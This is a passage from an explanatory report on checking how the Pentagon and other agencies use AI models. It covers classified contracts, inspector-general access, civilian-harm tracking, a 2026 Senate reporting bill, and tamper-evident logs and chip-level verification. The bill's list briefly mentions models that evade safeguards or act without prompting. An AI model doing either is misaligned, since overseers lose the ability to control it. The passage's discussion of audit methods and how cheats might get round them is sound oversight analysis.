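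Waivers were rare. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy was one of the only agencies using one. The department had waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. But it also listed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool shouldn't have needed a waiver. The low number of waivers is weak evidence that agencies follow the practices, because an agency that can reclassify a system has little reason to ask for a waiver and report it.

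### Why classified use is harder to check

On a classified network, the people who could recognise a breach often lack access to the records, and anyone with access can't publish what they find. The Intercept obtained OpenAI's contract dated February 27, 2026, but the government had blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. That section might let OpenAI inspect the Pentagon's use, let the Pentagon inspect OpenAI's safeguards, or do something else. The released papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks.

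The same contract lets OpenAI's engineers work inside military commands. They might see more of how the system is actually used than anyone else at a supplier, but their job is to help the military use it, and they depend on commanders' goodwill, so they aren't independent inspectors. Anthropic had even less information about how its models were used, and Amodei couldn't say whether they had played a part in the Minab strike.

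| | Supplier | Military | Auditor with clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' requests and the model's answers | Nothing if the military hosts the model; an undisclosed share if the supplier runs it | Whatever it logs | The same logs, on request |
| How the supplier trained the model | Full knowledge | What the supplier discloses | Mostly what the military holds |
| What happened afterwards | News reports, or what the customer chooses to tell it | Its own reports and investigations | Case files and interviews |
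| Freedom to publish | Very little | Decides what stays secret | Unclassified findings only |

Of the three parties, only the military can tell on its own which strike or arrest followed a model's answer, and it is also the party whose conduct is being checked.

The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) has a legal right of access to any people and materials it considers necessary (DoD OIG, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, 2026). The office took part in a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, had adopted Maven. It lists the resulting February 2026 report as classified, with no redacted version available. In June, the office began following up on open recommendations from earlier AI reports, including that one. The public can therefore infer that the inspectors recommended some change, but not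 what it was.

Checking compliance also requires information about results. The approval log for a strike on a school may look regular, and the error becomes visible only when someone finds out who died. US law requires the Pentagon to give the public a way to submit allegations of civilian casualties. DoD OIG (2026) found that officials ended funding for a data platform for tracking civilian harm, which had been on course to start in October 2025, and that many of the staff who worked on civilian harm left or moved to other jobs. The inspector general recommended a plan to make sure the department obeyed the law, but the under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed one.

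On the day that report came out, the commander of the war with Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) noted that the unfunded database could have helped corroborate such reports.

Journalists have trouble checking government AI systems even when military secrecy does not apply. Lighthouse Reports asked governments across Europe for details of their fraud-detection models, and after nearly two years only Rotterdam had handed one over.

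### The October 2026 Senate bill

In October 2026 the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand proposed that the Pentagon keep a closer watch on the companies behind its most advanced models. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, sets out what they would have to do:

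- describe their security practices and who has access to the model's weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model
- report past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting
- certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours
- report serious weaknesses or worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem is material

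The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the detailed rules. Which companies the rules cover could depend on how officials measure a deal's worth, because the 2025 agreements had high ceilings but small initial commitments. If officials counted the money committed instead of the ceiling, OpenAI's 2025 agreement alone wouldn't bring the company under the rules.

The bill would give the Pentagon much better information about its suppliers. But the duties listed would fall on companies, so no report would be required if an officer used a model for forbidden surveillance, as long as the model was secure and worked as intended. The duties also rely on companies reporting their own failures, the weakness that auditors criticised at DHS.

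The bill is still a proposal, and it will have to start again if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Parts of it could become law through the annual defence act, since Banks has described working on insider-threat reporting there, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. A June amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) included voluntary guidance on the same subject. Gillibrand also introduced a broader military AI bill that month, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026). It has similar reporting deadlines and would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of incidents, but no other senator had signed on to it, according to PolicyRisk.

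### Checking without disclosure

Some proposals would let an outsider check classified use without revealing it to the public. The simplest is to give auditors security clearances and let them read the records, though everyone else then has to trust the auditors. By reading a random sample, they can estimate how often users broke a rule, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the sample and on their ability to recognise a breach.

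A tamper-evident log reveals whether someone has edited the records before they are checked. A computer calculates a short code for each entry from its contents and the previous entry's code, so if anyone later changes or deletes an entry, every code after it stops matching. The coast guard could send the latest code to an outside inspector each midnight. The inspector could not reconstruct the searches from the code, but would find the mismatch if someone deleted the analyst's March lookup in April.

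The codes prove that nobody has altered the log since the last midnight. The system could still have written false entries, and staff could still tamper with an entry on the day it is written. The inspector should also choose which records to read only after receiving the code, so that nobody can alter those records in advance.

Uses missing from the log are harder to find. One method is to compare the log with a record that someone else keeps. If the supplier bills the coast guard for 61,200 requests in a month and the log contains 60,000, 1,200 are missing. The supplier needs to know only the number of requests, not their contents.

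*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a far more ambitious version for rival states that don't trust each other. It describes six largely separate ways to check what large numbers of AI chips are doing. Security features in the chips could record their activity, devices on the cables could examine the data passing between chips, and sensors could check whether power consumption matches the declared work. The other three ways rely on people and consist of whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff.

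The technical methods could one day prove which model ran, on what data and with what code, without revealing secrets. But Baker and colleagues expect determined cheats to get around them until engineers solve several open problems. They also designed the methods for thousands of chips running for months, but a small targeting unit may use far fewer. Even a perfect record of the computation wouldn't show whether a commander had good reason to believe that a building was a barracks. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and can help answer such questions, but they work only if someone who knows is willing to talk.

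Military officials can object that any outside check endangers operations. Every additional person with access could leak information or become a target for foreign spies. Patterns in requests can reveal a plan even if no one sees the records, since a sudden rise in requests about one coastline might warn an enemy of an attack. Commanders also can't stop in the middle of a battle to answer an auditor's questions.

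The objection about patterns is a good reason not to publish daily figures. It applies less to a code of fixed length sent at the same time every night, because the code looks the same whether or not an operation is about to begin. Auditors can also wait until an operation is over. There is a risk of leaks, but the government already accepts that risk with inspectors general, and a few people can read a sample of a few thousand records.

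Secrecy is also a poor reason to publish nothing. For a system like Maven, the inspector general could publish each year how many records the office reviewed, how many broke a rule, and how many recommendations remain open. An enemy would learn almost nothing about targets or methods from these figures. Accuracy figures are more sensitive, because an enemy who knew that the system failed in bad weather could wait for such weather before acting.
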